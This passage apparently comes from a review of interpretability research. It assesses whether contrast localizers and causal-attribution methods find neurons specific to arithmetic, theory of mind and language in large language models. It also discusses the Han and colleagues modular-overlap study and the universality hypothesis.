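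Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern for mathematics, and four for theory of mind. On average, removing the arithmetic units lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 points for removing random units. Some models had little accuracy to lose. Falcon-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 24.8% before any removal, about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

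In the four models where the theory-of-mind localizer seemed to work, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions by 14 to 16 points, while removing random units lowered it by 4 to 10. But in Qwen2.5-3B, removing the selected units lowered accuracy from 82% to 77%, while removing random units lowered it to 47%.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the two localizers on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). They removed the top 1% of units by setting them to zero, and compared the damage with that from removing random units or the 1% with the lowest t-values. On all six benchmarks, three for each ability, removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the control removals. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the bottom units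 did significantly more harm than removing the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, models lost more accuracy without the arithmetic units than without the theory-of-mind units.

### Why the reasoning localizers failed

Ten stories of each kind is a very small sample. If a unit's average activation differs between the two kinds by half a standard deviation, and most other units do not respond to the difference, the unit has only about a 10% chance of reaching the top 1% with 10 stories of each kind, compared with about 88% with 100 of each. A rule that always selects the top 1% of units will also return a full set when the model lacks the network it is meant to find.

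Having too few stimuli cannot fully explain the failures, because the arithmetic localizer used 100 problems of each kind and also failed. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this explanation for theory-of-mind localizers by creating 1,400 new stimuli and trying them on 20 models. Averaged over models and localizers, removing the selected units harmed theory-of-mind performance slightly more than removing the control units. The difference was clear only for localizers based on false beliefs or economic games. Removing these units also impaired the tracking of objects as they move in a story, so the units may not be specific to reasoning about minds.

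The contrasts may also be poor. The hard arithmetic problems used numbers between 100 and 200 and the easy ones numbers up to 20, so the localizer could have selected units that respond to longer numbers. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. Theory of mind may be even harder to isolate this way. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) applied localizers for all three abilities to one model. The selected units' preference for the target condition was 1.39 standard deviations for language, 0.54 for arithmetic and 0.15 for theory of mind.

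The bottom units were also a questionable control. Units with the lowest t have strongly negative values, which means that they respond more to the other condition, such as easy arithmetic, so they could easily matter for a mathematics test. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead used units whose t was close to zero.

The most basic problem is that localizers select units by how they respond, which can differ from how much they contribute to the model's output. Suppose unit A's activation differs by 5 between two conditions, but nothing later in the model uses it. Unit B's activation differs by only 0.5, but each unit of change raises the right answer's logit by 2. A localizer would select A over B, even though only B affects the logit, raising it by 1.

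*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that the two ways of ranking neurons give different results in practice. Removing the neurons chosen for Chinese by estimated effect hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested. Removing those chosen for English the same way did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. The paper concludes that most models have some language-specific structure, but that which language shows it, and how cleanly, depends on the measure of importance.

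### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by their estimated causal effect. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

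They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from four families. In each model, the analysis had four steps:

1. Keep the tasks on which the model gets both prompts right in at least 60% of pairs.

2. Use attribution patching, applied to neurons instead of edges, to score every MLP neuron on each pair of prompts, and add up the scores for each task.

3. For each task, keep the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

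4. Calculate the Jaccard index between the sets of neurons for every two tasks.

Each model therefore has a table of overlaps between tasks, and researchers can compare these tables without matching neurons across models. Suppose addition and code share neurons 12 and 40 in one model and neurons 7 and 300 in another. The neurons are different, but both tables show that addition and code overlap.

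Averaged across the six models, the overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, during another task, replaced their activations with misleading values from the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 when they were not. This result is not circular, because the researchers never tested a task's neurons on that same task.

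They also checked that the pattern was present in every model, and not only in the average.

| Model | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy loss within domains | Accuracy loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 23.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4% | 2.6% | 24.0 points | 2.1 points |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.9% | 2.3% | 26.4 points | 2.1 points |
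| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.7% | 3.3% | 18.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.2% | 3.5% | 25.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Mistral-Large-123B | 12.5% | 2.9% | 23.1 points | 2.7 points |

The finer pattern was also similar across models. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two lists are ranked, averaged 0.70 between the models' overlap tables. So if tasks A and B overlap more than tasks C and D in one model, the same is true in another model about 85% of the time. For the accuracy losses, tau was 0.59, or about 80% agreement.

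Because all six models have the pattern, averaging over models cannot have created it.

### How separate the domains are

The averages over tasks hide some differences. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it accounts for 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs, or about two-thirds. Many of those pairs are closely related tasks, such as adding two numbers and adding three.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within the domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
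|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be 19 points instead of 26. Social reasoning again gave the weakest result. Its overlap was significantly higher within the domain, but the difference in accuracy losses was not statistically significant.

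The domains are also less separate than the word "modular" suggests. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, still at least 30 times what chance would produce. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Specialisation is therefore strongest among the neurons that matter most to a task, and how modular a model looks depends partly on the threshold.

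The size of the accuracy losses also depends on the method, because misleading activations push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, misleading activations lowered accuracy within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, but setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by only 6.2. For social reasoning, setting neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 1.5 points within the domain and 0.6 in other domains. If setting neurons to zero makes so little difference even when they were chosen for their causal effect, it is less surprising that Jamaa and colleagues found no effect of removing theory-of-mind units.

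*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models and found a more mixed result. Circuits for grammar and word forms overlapped little with circuits for reasoning and factual knowledge, but the grammar and word-form circuits also overlapped little with each other. However, each circuit did other tasks of its own kind better than tasks of the other kind.

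The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Han and colleagues also found low overlap between language tasks, and it stands out mainly because language overlaps with other domains by just 1.0%. Three of their eight language tasks are also versions of the same test of whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) gives reason to expect those three to overlap.

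### Shared vocabulary and the GPT-2 baseline

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. Physical reasoning prompts mention objects and materials, and social ones mention people and feelings, so neurons that respond to those words could produce the same pattern without any reasoning.

To test whether similar prompts could explain the shared neurons, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. They then used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups, based on either shared neurons or one of the text measures, and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, from about 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. Groups based on shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of the four text measures scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than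 the similarity of their prompts would predict, although this effect was much smaller when the researchers controlled for sentence meaning rather than individual words.

These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. The researchers measured attribution at the last token before the answer, where some neurons may simply raise the logits of certain kinds of word. The arithmetic tasks all have numbers as answers, so a neuron that favours numbers could appear in every task's set. Comparing tasks with the same kind of answer but different reasoning would help rule this out.

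The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small. It got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the three reasoning domains, because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on the model being able to do the tasks and is not built into the prompts.

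GPT-2 small is a rather weak control, however. The top 0.1% of its neurons is only 37, so a single shared neuron raises the overlap between two tasks from 0 to 1.4%. Attribution scores also mean little when the model barely responds to the difference between two prompts. A large model with random weights, or an early checkpoint of OLMo 2, would be a closer comparison.

### The universality hypothesis

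Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis is that different networks develop largely the same features and circuits. Whether the evidence supports it depends on how closely two mechanisms must match to count as the same.

Han and colleagues provide good evidence that models from different families divide tasks among their neurons in a similar way. But their tables cannot show whether the models solve a task by the same method. For example, two models could both use separate neurons for addition and grammar but still add numbers differently.

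The researchers suggest that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems, because it appears in both brains and language models. They compare this with echolocation, which evolved separately in bats and in whales and dolphins. But language models learn from text written by people, so they are not independent of human brains in the way bats are independent of whales. The six models also share a basic design and similar training, so they are not independent of each other either. Although the four domains come from brain research, nobody has scanned people doing many of these particular tasks.

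According to one theory, the brain specialises because using few neurons for each task saves energy. Training a language model involves no penalty for using more neurons, yet some specialisation still appears, so saving energy cannot be necessary for it.

Evidence about the circuits themselves is older and comes mostly from small models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. In the models large enough to learn indirect object identification, the algorithm was much the same as in GPT-2 small and ended with name movers.

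The heads doing each job differed between models and could change during training within a single model. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the algorithm stayed much the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

The circuits differed in more than which heads they used. Pythia-160M's circuit had no heads for detecting repeated names, although the larger models' circuits did. Heads that lower the probability of names already in the prompt worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but helped in Pythia by suppressing the wrong name. Franco and colleagues later found that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M also differ in which prompts share a circuit.

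Tigges and colleagues warn that all their models come from one family and were trained on the same data, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. Testing the stricter version of universality would require tracing circuits for harder tasks in unrelated model families and checking whether both the steps and the division of labour match.
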